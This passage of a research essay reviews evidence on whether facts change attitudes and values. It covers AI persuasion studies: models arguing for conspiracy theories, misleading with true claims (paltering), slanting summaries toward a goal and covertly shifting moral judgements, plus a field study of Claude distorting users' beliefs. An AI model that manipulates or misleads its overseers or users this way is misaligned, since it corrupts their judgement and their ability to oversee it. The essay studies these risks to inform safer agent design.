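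Republicans and Democrats responded differently, which the averages don't show. With both samples combined, Republicans' policy preferences moved by about 0.16 standard deviations, while Democrats' hardly moved. This may be partly because Republicans' beliefs moved about twice as far. Democrats also had less room to become more favourable.

Grigorieff and colleagues made one debatable decision about which answers count as beliefs. Their index of beliefs includes agreement that there are currently too many immigrants in the United States, but "too many" compares the number with what it ought to be. This classification affects how to interpret their analysis of the Transatlantic Trends Survey, which told a random part of its respondents only how large the immigrant population was. The information made people less likely to say there were too many immigrants, by 0.33 standard deviations in the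 United States and 0.24 in the other countries, but it changed neither their worries about immigration nor their policy preferences. It therefore left attitudes unchanged only if "too many" counts as a belief. If it counts as an attitude, the same data show that information about numbers can change an attitude. Designers deciding what to put into B and what into W would have to settle many such cases.

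Facts about immigration procedure had a larger effect on policy preferences. In a 2023 YouGov survey experiment with 1,000 Americans, two thirds read a 150-word text about either the costs and delays of legal immigration or its limits on who can get a visa. The rest read neutral facts. The share who thought legal immigration was difficult rose by 11 percentage points from 40 per cent, and the share who wanted to increase it or make it easier rose by 13 points from 35 per cent, each with a margin of error of about 6 points. The subject was new to most participants; only 8 per cent had known that an American's aunts and uncles cannot get a green card through the family connection.

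Here the attitude moved about as far as the belief, as one would expect of a derived preference. Someone who thinks five years is a reasonable wait, and believes that immigrants wait two, will want stricter rules. If they learn that the wait is twenty years, they will want looser rules, even though they still think five is right. The survey had no question about what wait people considered reasonable, so it cannot show whether their attitudes changed for this reason. It also had no later follow-up.

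Evidence about whether a policy works is another kind of fact that obviously bears on support for it. A meta-analysis pooled 35 comparisons, with 30,858 participants, in which some people received evidence that a policy was effective. The evidence raised support for the policy by 0.11 standard deviations on average. The effect was reliable but small, even though the evidence concerned exactly what the policy was meant to achieve.

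### Fact-checks of politicians

Political campaigns are a harder test because people have already taken sides. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, reports two experiments run during the 2016 American presidential campaign. In the first, 1,203 people from a polling firm's panel and 2,983 from Mechanical Turk read one of several articles. Some read about Donald Trump's convention speech, which had described rising crime. Others read the same article with a fact-check citing official statistics that showed a long decline in violent crime.

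Trump's supporters accepted the correction. On a five-point scale of how much crime had risen, their average answer in the polling firm's sample was 4.17 after the uncorrected article, 3.31 after the fact-check, and 3.62 when the fact-check was accompanied by a quote from Trump's campaign chairman rejecting the statistics. Their opinion of Trump, on another five-point scale, was lower by 0.10 in one sample and 0.21 in the other, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The second experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate and corrected a claim about jobs leaving Michigan and Ohio. Both sides' beliefs again became more accurate. Five days later, Trump's supporters were slightly less inclined to say he had won the debate, but just as likely to vote for him.

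Samples of this size can miss a modest effect. The estimate of −0.21, for example, is compatible with anything from no change to a fall of nearly half a point. Coppock, Gross and colleagues could detect smaller effects in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, which had 17,681 participants in eight experiments during the 2020 campaign. They tested 21 widely shared false claims and a professional organisation's published fact-checks of them. The fact-checks reduced belief in the claims by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, and about two thirds of the effect remained after a week. Attitudes towards the politicians and groups concerned moved by less than half a point out of 100.

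Opinions of politicians may still depend on beliefs about them. If someone supports a candidate because of taxes or judges, one false statement about crime would have little effect on that support. Coppock and colleagues also note that the effects of misinformation might build up over many false claims, which their experiments could not show. The effects of accurate information from an AI agent might build up too, since the agent might report to its overseers every day for years.

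### Why attitudes may not follow beliefs

The simplest explanation for an attitude that doesn't change is that the fact was irrelevant to it. People who dislike immigration because they expect crime have no reason to change their minds when they learn that there are fewer immigrants than they thought. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and Grigorieff and colleagues argue that what people think immigrants are like matters more than how many they think there are. Their evidence is suggestive, but they gave the two kinds of information to different samples in different surveys instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other.

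*Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?* (2026) found that people's support for campaigns to inform the public about inequality did not depend on whether they believed the campaigns work. Among more than 3,000 respondents, those who doubted that such campaigns change people's views on redistribution were less supportive of them. But when the researchers gave a random group evidence that many of these campaigns fail, the group's belief in them changed strongly and its support did not. Perhaps people want the public to be informed whether or not it changes anyone's mind, in which case their support may be closer to a basic preference than it first appears.

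Hopkins and colleagues prefer another explanation, that attitudes to immigration are "grounded in stable values and predispositions", which people often form early in life. They add that hostility may lead people to give high estimates of immigrant numbers. This would help designers who want to protect overseers' values, because it suggests that a single fact rarely changes those values. But Hopkins and colleagues inferred the stable values from the lack of an effect rather than measuring them. *Public Support for Environmental Regulation* (2025) has a related weakness. It concludes that support for climate policy depends less on knowing the details of the policy than on ideology, especially a preference for pro-environmental policies. That preference is so close to the attitude it is supposed to explain that we learn little from it about people's underlying values.

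People may also reason towards conclusions they already favour, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. According to the literature reviewed in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes* (2024), they can do so only as far as they can find a reasonable justification. In the causal diagram, this would be an arrow from W to B, because what people want would affect what they believe.

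The experiments give little support to the crudest version, in which people reject unwelcome facts. Republicans updated more than Democrats when given favourable facts about immigrants, and Trump's supporters accepted corrections of Trump. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) likewise contrasts an older, sceptical literature with recent findings that people typically move in the direction of the evidence. A subtler version remains possible, in which people accept a fact but find reasons not to let it count. Compared with Trump supporters who read the article without the fact-check, those who read it with the fact-check thought crime had risen less, but they also rated the article as less fair. In the polling firm's sample, they also trusted official crime statistics less.

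Sometimes attitudes change along with beliefs, but so weakly that a small study would miss it. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports an experiment in which 935 people sceptical about climate change read a newspaper article about either the climate or another topic. The climate article raised belief in the urgency of climate change by 0.23 standard deviations. It raised an index that gave equal weight to this belief, support for climate policies, willingness to act and a donation by only 0.072. Since the belief is a quarter of the index, the other three outcomes can have risen by only about 0.02 on average. Reliably detecting an effect of even 0.05 would require about 12,500 participants in a simple comparison of two groups.

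### Several beliefs at once

Researchers often estimate how much an attitude depends on a belief by dividing the change in the attitude by the change in the belief. If a report raised the shareholders' belief in the harm by 0.3 and their approval of filters by 1 point, the estimate would be 3.3 points for a change from complete disbelief to certainty. The estimate is valid only if the report affects approval solely through that belief.

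Information seldom changes only one belief. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025) describes an experiment on Covid-19 vaccines that measured four beliefs about each vaccine before and after people received information. They came to think that the vaccines prevented more infections and hospital admissions, and that side effects were less common. If their preferences among vaccines changed too, comparing them before and after could not show which belief was responsible. Grigorieff and colleagues have the same problem because they gave people five statistics together. Similarly, a report on the smoke might make the shareholders angry at the managers who kept quiet about it. If that anger led them to approve, the designers would wrongly attribute their approval to the belief about harm.

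Even when only one belief changes, the division can give a misleading average. Balla-Elliott (2025), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, shows that the standard methods give most weight to the people whose beliefs move furthest. These may be the people to whom the belief matters least, because anyone whose decision depends on a fact has a reason to look it up beforehand. Suppose the shareholders fall into two equal groups:

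| | Change in belief | Effect of belief on approval, from 0 to 1 | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed shareholders | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Other shareholders | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 6 | 1 |

Dividing the average change in approval by the average change in belief gives 3.3, but the average effect of belief is 6. Balla-Elliott reanalysed six recent experiments, on subjects ranging from the choice of a university degree to protest. The average effect was larger than the standard estimate in five of them and more than twice as large in two. The method may therefore explain some of the weak links between beliefs and attitudes. The correction does not help when the attitude did not change in any group, and it does not solve the problem of several beliefs changing together.

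A more basic limit is that these experiments measure the wrong kind of preference for testing the proposal. Support for a policy is a derived preference, so it can change while values stay the same. It can also stay the same while values change. For example, a report that doubled B and halved W would not change the shareholders' support for filters. A change in attitude is therefore not evidence against separating beliefs from values, nor is the lack of a change evidence for it.

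Changes in attitude can be hard to classify when the facts people learn are about other people's opinions. Before the 2022 Brazilian election, researchers corrected people's beliefs about what others thought of certain policies, then asked them again for their own views. *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information* reports that supporters of Lula, the left-wing candidate, became slightly less favourable to the policies on abortion and the Amazon, by about 0.04 standard deviations. They had learned nothing about what the policies would do. They may have treated other people's opinions as evidence, which would make the change a derived one, or they may have just moved closer to the majority.

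### What a direct test would measure

Hopkins, Grigorieff, Nyhan, Coppock and their colleagues all measured beliefs and attitudes, but none of them measured basic values before and after people learned the facts. A direct test would need to measure all three. Researchers could ask the shareholders how likely the smoke is to make people ill, whether the factory should fit filters, and how much dividend they would give up to prevent one case of illness if they were certain that filters would prevent it. Asking them to assume certainty is meant to keep their first answer from affecting their third.

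The researchers should also ask the third question about a different factory, which the report does not mention. New evidence about one chimney gives nobody a reason to pay more for preventing illness near another, but someone who has come to care more about such illness should care about it there too. The combination of answers would help to distinguish several kinds of change:

| Belief in the harm | Price put on one illness here | Price put on one illness elsewhere | Likely explanation |
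|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged | Only derived preferences have changed |
| Rises | Rises | Unchanged | The price includes another belief, such as how severe the illness is here |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Values have changed, perhaps because of the belief |
| Unchanged | Rises | Rises | Values have changed by another route, such as photographs |

The third row is still ambiguous, because a report can carry emotion as well as evidence. To separate the two, researchers could randomly assign shareholders to receive the evidence alone, the photographs alone, both or neither. They would also need several reports that shift different beliefs by different amounts, to tell which belief mattered. Asking again after a month would show whether a change lasted or the report had only briefly drawn attention to the subject. Because questions about values can make people think about their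 values, a random part of the sample should answer them only at the end.

Such an experiment could estimate λ, the share of shareholders whose values follow their beliefs, which a programmer has to choose before running a simulation. If the evidence alone raised the share who believe in the harm from 0.4 to 0.6 and the share who care about it from 0.4 to 0.5, λ would be about 0.5. This estimate assumes that the evidence changes values only by changing that belief, and that it is equally likely to persuade people whose values follow their beliefs and people whose values don't. Balla-Elliott's results give reason to doubt the second assumption, since people who care about a subject may have already looked into it.

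## Experiments with AI systems that try to persuade people

Survey researchers usually show everyone the same few facts. An AI agent can choose facts to suit the person and answer each objection, so experiments where people talk with an AI system are closer to what an overseer would face. In most of these experiments the system is free to lie, so it is hard to tell what effect a ban on lying would have. One study added such a ban and compared the results.

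### Arguing for a conspiracy theory with true claims

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again. A separate fact-checking model classed 91 per cent of the theories as false, so greater belief was nearly always a mistake.

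The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last column gives the share of checkable claims that the fact-checker scored as false, counting only the model's claims in favour of the theory.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
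| Standard, free to invent evidence | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

Under the truth rule, belief in the theories rose by about 60 per cent less than when the same model could invent evidence, while arguments against the theories were not measurably less persuasive. An agent arguing for something true would therefore lose little persuasive power by accepting the rule. The researchers recruited a new sample for each version and did not preregister the third experiment, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within a row.

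Part of the drop came from conversations in which GPT-4o would not argue for the theory, which made up 14.8 per cent of conversations under the rule and about 3 per cent without it. In these conversations, the model would start presenting accurate facts and often end up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, belief rose by nearly 8 points, 64 per cent of the earlier effect. If it had argued for it every time with the same success, the average rise would have been nearly 8 points instead of 4.6. So about three points of the seven-point drop came from refusals and about four from weaker arguments.

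Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to GPT-4o's refusals, but based on their figures, the split between causes seems more even. This split is approximate because GPT-4o may have refused mainly when a theory was hardest to defend, and people might have resisted those theories anyway.

When GPT-4o did argue the case, belief rose by nearly 8 points, which is the best available measurement of paltering by an AI system. The model could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, and place true claims side by side so that they implied something false. About one in 17 of its supporting claims was still false, which may account for some of the rise. But in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 5.1 points under the rule, and by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the two experiments without it.

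People's belief was easy to correct, at least straight away. In the first two experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted each false claim. Belief fell below its starting level. This kind of correction would have much less to rebut if nearly every claim in the conversation were true.

### Differences between models

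In the fourth experiment, the researchers again allowed invented evidence and assigned participants at random to one of four models, all among the most capable at the time. The table covers the conversations in which they told the model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Change in belief | How often it argued for the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
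| Grok 4 (xAI) | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of these conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 per cent. Its built-in safeguards therefore had a larger effect than the truth rule had on GPT-4o, without any instruction from the researchers. The other three models show that more capable models don't automatically have such safeguards.

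Claude's rate of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini, and it persuaded people at least as much. The models differ in too many ways for this to be a clean test, but it gives no sign that a model is more persuasive when it makes more false claims.

Participants' opinions of the models were not a reliable warning sign. In the first experiment, people thought the model that argued for their theory made stronger arguments and gave them more new information than the model that argued against it. When the researchers pooled all four experiments and counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, the ratings slightly favoured the model that argued against the theory. People were more careful about what they would say in public. Claude, Grok and Gemini increased the share of participants willing to post in favour of their theory by only 4 to 9 percentage points,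 and none of these increases was statistically clear.

### Summaries that keep every fact

Designers might respond to paltering by requiring the agent to report every relevant fact. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests how much room this requirement leaves for misleading people. Each of its 160 scenarios describes someone making a decision, such as a family choosing health insurance, and lists three facts in favour of the option and three against. A model summarises the facts twice, once as a neutral adviser and once in a role with a stake in the decision, such as an enrolment specialist whose employer wants more families to sign up. The instructions never ask it to deceive anyone.

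The 12 model configurations the researchers tested left out almost nothing. The share of unfavourable facts included in the summaries fell only from 99.6 to 98.5 per cent when the model had a goal. The order and wording changed much more. The researchers paired every favourable fact in a summary with every unfavourable one and noted which came first. When the model had a goal, the favourable fact came first in about 11 more pairs out of every hundred, with ties counted as half.

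To assess wording, a second model scored each statement +1 if it made a fact sound better for the goal than a neutral statement would, −1 if it made the fact sound worse, and 0 otherwise. The average score rose by 0.20, with increases in every configuration. In one case, the neutral summary listed a family's maximum yearly cost as 8,900 dollars, while the other summary called it "just" 8,900 dollars. The second summary also described the lack of cover outside the insurer's network as an "emergency safety net" and said this kept premiums low, which was not among the facts supplied.

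Larger models and models that reason before answering were not consistently more neutral. The subject mattered more. Distortion was strongest in media, workplace and financial scenarios and almost absent in legal ones. When Giannouris and colleagues told two of the smaller models not to soften or amplify any fact, the shift in wording fell by more than 60 per cent but did not disappear.

JANUS measures what models write, and no reader made a decision based on the summaries. The evidence that the summaries mislead comes from two annotators who compared 50 pairs without knowing which summary was written with the goal. They named that summary as more favourable than the evidence warranted in 56 per cent of their judgements on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and in 14 per cent on the 25 pairs with the lowest. This supports using the scores as a rough guide, but it is little evidence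 of how much a distorted summary would influence an overseer.

An answer's detail and tone can also influence people without making it false. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 304 participants that varied how detailed AI answers were and how confident they sounded. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. An agent could learn to use that tone whether or not its confidence was justified, and checking its factual claims might not catch this.

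### How often persuaders mislead without lying

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, counted misleading statements separately from false ones. Participants answered reasoning questions, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. They then discussed some of their answers with a persuader, either GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers assigned each persuader a right or wrong answer to defend and explicitly allowed the models to lie.

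When the models defended wrong answers, they made false statements in 94 per cent of conversations and misleading ones in 68 per cent. Human persuaders also made misleading statements less often than false ones. A persuader misled without also saying something false in only 51 of all 3,563 conversations, or 1.4 per cent.

This does not show that paltering would be rare under a truth rule. A persuader who may lie has no reason to stop at misleading truths, and GPT-4o's results with the conspiracy theories show what can happen when lying is forbidden. Newer models may also rely more on misleading statements. On the same set of questions, GPT-5 used them in 84 per cent of the conversations in which it defended a wrong answer, compared with 66 per cent for GPT-4.5. Both models made false statements in almost all of these conversations.

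The count is uncertain because the two people who checked a sample of the conversations often disagreed about what was misleading. Their agreement was 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement on the other categories, which included false statements, ranged from 0.48 to 0.86. Designers who wanted to ban misleading statements as well as false ones would be training the agent on labels that careful readers often disagree about.

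Overseers who depend on an agent for information usually don't learn whether its answers were correct, which may make it harder for them to notice over time that it is unreliable. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, an assistant defended wrong answers to four questions, then argued against the participant's confident and correct answer to a fifth. On the fifth question, 48 per cent of participants who never learned the correct answers gave in, compared with 21 per cent of those who learned the correct answer after each question.

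Arguing for the truth does give a persuader some advantage when people already know something about the question. Jones and colleagues estimate that for people 90 per cent confident in their answer, a model succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when it defended the truth, but for people 50 per cent confident the difference was about one point. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, report a larger gap. Quiz takers gave the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 89 per cent of the time when it was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. That gap exaggerates the advantage, since some quiz takers would have chosen the right answer without hearing Claude's argument.

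### Political attitudes

The largest study of AI persuasion measured attitudes rather than beliefs about factual matters such as conspiracy theories and quiz questions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. One version of GPT-4o moved agreement by 11.8 points compared with a control group. Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

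These effects are much larger than those of single facts in the survey experiments. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the number of checkable claims accounted for roughly half of the explainable variation in persuasion. Tailoring messages to what the model knew about each person added less than half a point on average. One chosen fact about immigration may not change an attitude, but a conversation supplies many facts, all selected to support one position.

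In a follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether quantity was responsible. AI systems moved political attitudes 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Limiting volume therefore reduces persuasion without anyone having to judge what is misleading, but it also reduces what an overseer can learn.

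The 2025 study also tested selecting replies for persuasiveness. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would shift a person's attitude most, and at each turn sent the best of at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of the open models from 7.3 points to about 9.6. Across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The false claims may not be why the models were more persuasive, because a model that makes more claims may simply make more mistakes. Even so, an agent trained on its overseers' approval could become less accurate even if nobody rewarded inaccuracy.

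None of this shows that anyone's values changed, because agreement with a political position is mostly a derived preference. In one experiment in the 2026 study, AI systems raised more than three times as much extra money for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did. This doesn't show a change in values either, since donors may have learned how much good a donation does rather than come to care more about children.

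### Moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing influence on values. Fifty-three people, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one event, a manager promoted a relative despite her poor performance. After rating each event, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the event again. For four events, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven participants rated all the events again two weeks later.

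| Event and chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated below 5, chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Rated above 5, chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Event not discussed (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The sample is small, and the result for the stricter direction comes from 26 people, because nobody else rated a discussed event below 5. A greater weakness is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, except when a rating was exactly 5. People who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even without persuasion. Thinking about an event for five minutes may also bring to mind reasons on the other side. The experiment therefore can't show that the chatbot could have made a lenient person more lenient or a strict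 person stricter, a problem that choosing the direction at random would have solved.

Teng and colleagues checked for the first problem by dividing the undiscussed events into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group's ratings changed during the session, while ratings of the discussed events did, so the immediate effect is probably real. The lasting effect is less certain. Over the next two weeks, ratings of undiscussed events that had started above 5 fell without any persuasion, while ratings of the discussed ones held steady. The two sets of ratings moved closer together, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that the effect grew stronger. They report no test of whether the whole two-week change was larger for discussed events than for undiscussed ones that started on the same side of 5.

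These ratings also probably do not measure basic values. The one-sentence descriptions leave out many details, and the chatbot was instructed to supply them. It was to bring up pressure on the wrongdoer, missing information, or reversible harm to make people more lenient, and foreseeable or irreversible harm to make them stricter. A participant who imagines that a manager was under pressure from the owners may judge that manager less harshly while still disapproving of favouritism as much as before. Judgements of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved hardly changed, though Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot was not trying to change them.

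The study did not measure participants' views on favouritism in general, or on a similar case the chatbot had not discussed. A shift in those views would have been better evidence that a value had changed, which is also why a direct test on the shareholders should include a question about a second factory.

### What a truthfulness rule prevents and what it lets through

When GPT-4o tries to change people's beliefs, a truthfulness rule stops it from inventing evidence, which removes more than half of its power to mislead. The rule may work less well on the agent in the proposal. GPT-4o was following a request and wasn't rewarded for persuading anyone, and much of the benefit came from conversations in which it gave up. An agent rewarded for approval during training would have a reason to keep trying and to get better at choosing true claims that mislead. Designers would need to check its claims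 instead of just asking it to be accurate. Automated fact-checkers can already check individual statements, but the low agreement about misleading statements suggests that no comparable check exists for the impression that statements create together.

A truth rule probably does little directly to protect values. Nobody has yet compared persuasion with and without such a rule while measuring basic values, but the moral judgement experiment suggests what would happen. The chatbot's instructions told it to use evidence and admit uncertainty openly, and didn't permit it to lie. It worked mainly by asking questions and suggesting what to weigh. Neither requires false statements, so a truth rule would have changed those conversations very little. The rule would protect values mainly where a false belief would have changed them, as when an invented story about the factory's neighbours makes the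 shareholders stop caring about them.

A path-specific objective would remove the agent's reason to hold such conversations, provided that what they change counts as a value. It would not protect against paltering, the use of true claims to leave a false impression, because paltering works through belief. Designers who combined the two safeguards would therefore still need something else, such as a second informant, to deal with paltering.

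## Observations of deployed AI assistants

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI system which view to promote, but nobody does this when a person asks an assistant for advice at home. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that it might be distorting what users believed or valued. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the study used records that outsiders rarely see. It counted distorted beliefs separately from distorted value judgements, so it is the closest thing to field evidence on the proposal's two variables.

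### Three kinds of distortion

The sample was 1,499,397 consumer conversations, drawn at random from the week of 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and colleagues define a conversation as harming a user's autonomy if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in keeping with their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to think the land is scrub. It might describe the land accurately but press them into the view that economic needs come first, when they really care about the forest. Or it might draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

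Sharma and colleagues define values as guiding principles that hold across many situations, similar to basic preferences. Because a transcript seldom reveals a person's principles, they mainly measured "potential", meaning how much opportunity a conversation created for distortion.

They measured that potential differently for beliefs and for values. The rating for beliefs depends mostly on what the assistant does, such as confirming a delusion or inventing a fact. The rating for values depends largely on how much the user defers to the assistant's moral judgement. It can reach the highest level when a user keeps asking whether they are a good person, even if the answers match what they already thought. But if an assistant showed emotionally moving photographs to a user who never asked for its moral opinion, the rating would probably miss any effect on their values.

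### How the classifier worked

Language models read the conversations, partly to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded those that were plainly technical, factual or malicious, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then followed long written instructions to rate each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. To develop the instructions, the researchers grouped summaries of earlier conversations by theme. They also had another Claude model question a researcher about invented examples until the model judged the boundaries between levels clear enough.

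To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 English-language conversations on seven scales covering the three kinds of distortion and four aspects of the user's situation, such as vulnerability. Opus matched the human's rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "moderate" would be within one level of every label except "none".

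Fifty conversations are also too few to test the rarest category. Severe distortion of beliefs made up about 1 per cent of the conversations that reached Opus, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent could account for all of these cases. Haiku's screening causes a smaller error in the other direction by missing some cases. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12 per cent of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion.

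### How often it happened

Anthropic's own summary of the study gives approximate rates at each level:

| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, the most common use. The overall averages therefore understate the risk for people who consult an assistant about personal matters.

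When users' beliefs were at risk, the assistant seldom made things up. Much more often it confirmed what a user already suspected, with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user came back with a larger claim. When users' values were at risk, they asked for verdicts ("am I wrong?") on their own conduct or on people they knew, and rarely argued with the answer. These conversations usually didn't escalate.

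### Spouses in both categories

Opus had instructions to separate factual claims from value judgements. For example, "you're burned out" is a factual claim, and "you deserve better treatment" is a value judgement. Calling someone a narcissist falls under beliefs because it is a diagnosis, while calling someone selfish falls under values. One conversation can count in both categories.

Beliefs and value judgements are hard to separate in conversations about marital conflict. The study describes one group of conversations, filed under beliefs, in which the assistant heard one side of a quarrel and called the other spouse's behaviour "gaslighting" or "textbook abuse". In another group, filed under value judgements, the assistant passed moral verdicts on spouses, again using "gaslighting" and "abuse", along with "narcissism", which the instructions treat as factual. The instructions also give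 "She systematically abused you for two years" as an example of a value judgement, although its truth depends partly on what she did.

"Abuse" is a thick concept, like "cruelty", so a user who accepts that their spouse is abusive accepts both a description and a condemnation. Even the study's detailed instructions did not separate the two.

### When a change of value is not the user's own

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They counted a user's values as distorted only if the user took on a moral stance from the conversation and later expressed regret or discomfort about it, or disowned it, because of the assistant's influence. For example, "You made me think X was okay, but it's not who I am" would qualify.

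The instructions treat reflection and dialogue as legitimate ways for people to learn and refine their values. If a user thinks over the assistant's view and finds that it fits, that counts as moral learning, even if their position has changed. The same is true if the user puts into words a value they already held, or drops a judgement because the assistant corrected a factual mistake behind it, since a derived preference should respond to evidence. One sign the classifier uses is whether the user says "I've decided" or "you convinced me".

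The study's test is whether people stand by the change in their values, whereas the proposal's test depends on what they would have valued under a default policy. If a shareholder cares twice as much after seeing the photographs and is glad of it, the change is legitimate by the study's standard, but the agent would still get no credit under the proposal.

The study's standard allows more good influence, but it misses influence that succeeds completely, because the person then has no regrets. Bob, who comes to want conspiracy theories in Carroll and colleagues' example, would not count as a case as long as he still wanted them.

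The classifier found no actual distortion of values in the sample. It found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720, and of actions in 0.018 per cent, or about 270. This is weak evidence that values are safer than beliefs. The study required regret before counting a distortion of values, but it counted a false belief once the user clearly adopted it and attributed it to the conversation. Most of these users went on believing, so requiring regret would have removed most of the belief cases. The researchers also never found a real example of value distortion to test the classifier on, so nobody knows whether it would recognise one. They warn against taking the zero as proof of absence.

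### What users approved of

Claude's users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on 563,612 such conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8 per cent had a thumbs-up. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than this average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. Users who regretted something they had done on the assistant's advice gave lower ratings. They also report low ratings for actual distortion of values, but these come from the untested classifier, and low ratings are to be expected in a category defined by regret.

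An agent trained on these ratings might therefore learn to give more answers of this kind. But the ratings don't show that users approved because their beliefs or values changed. A user who wants a verdict may be pleased just to get one, and confirming a suspicion can please a user without changing their mind. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

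Developers often train assistants on a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer, rather than on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit replies that took over the user's judgement. They generated 32 replies to each conversation and had the preference model choose among them. The replies it chose took over the user's judgement about as often as unselected replies did, so the model neither encouraged the behaviour much nor discouraged it.

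The grading in this test was rough. In one example, a tired user asks the assistant to decide what to do next. Both replies recommend eating first and then going back to work. The preference model gave 0.84 to the reply phrased as orders and −0.14 to the one that returned the decision to the user. Sharma and colleagues classed only the former as disempowering, although the advice was nearly the same.

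The thumbs data are also the study's only evidence on trends, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took months. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain all of the increase. Better models may also draw fewer complaints about basic errors, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

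### Evidence from ordinary use

In the study, nobody had told Claude to change anyone's mind, and in the worst cases users asked it to judge for them. Persuasion experiments could easily miss this. An overseer with hundreds of decisions to make might likewise start asking the agent how much the neighbours' health should count. A path-specific objective gives the agent no reason to seek or decline that role.

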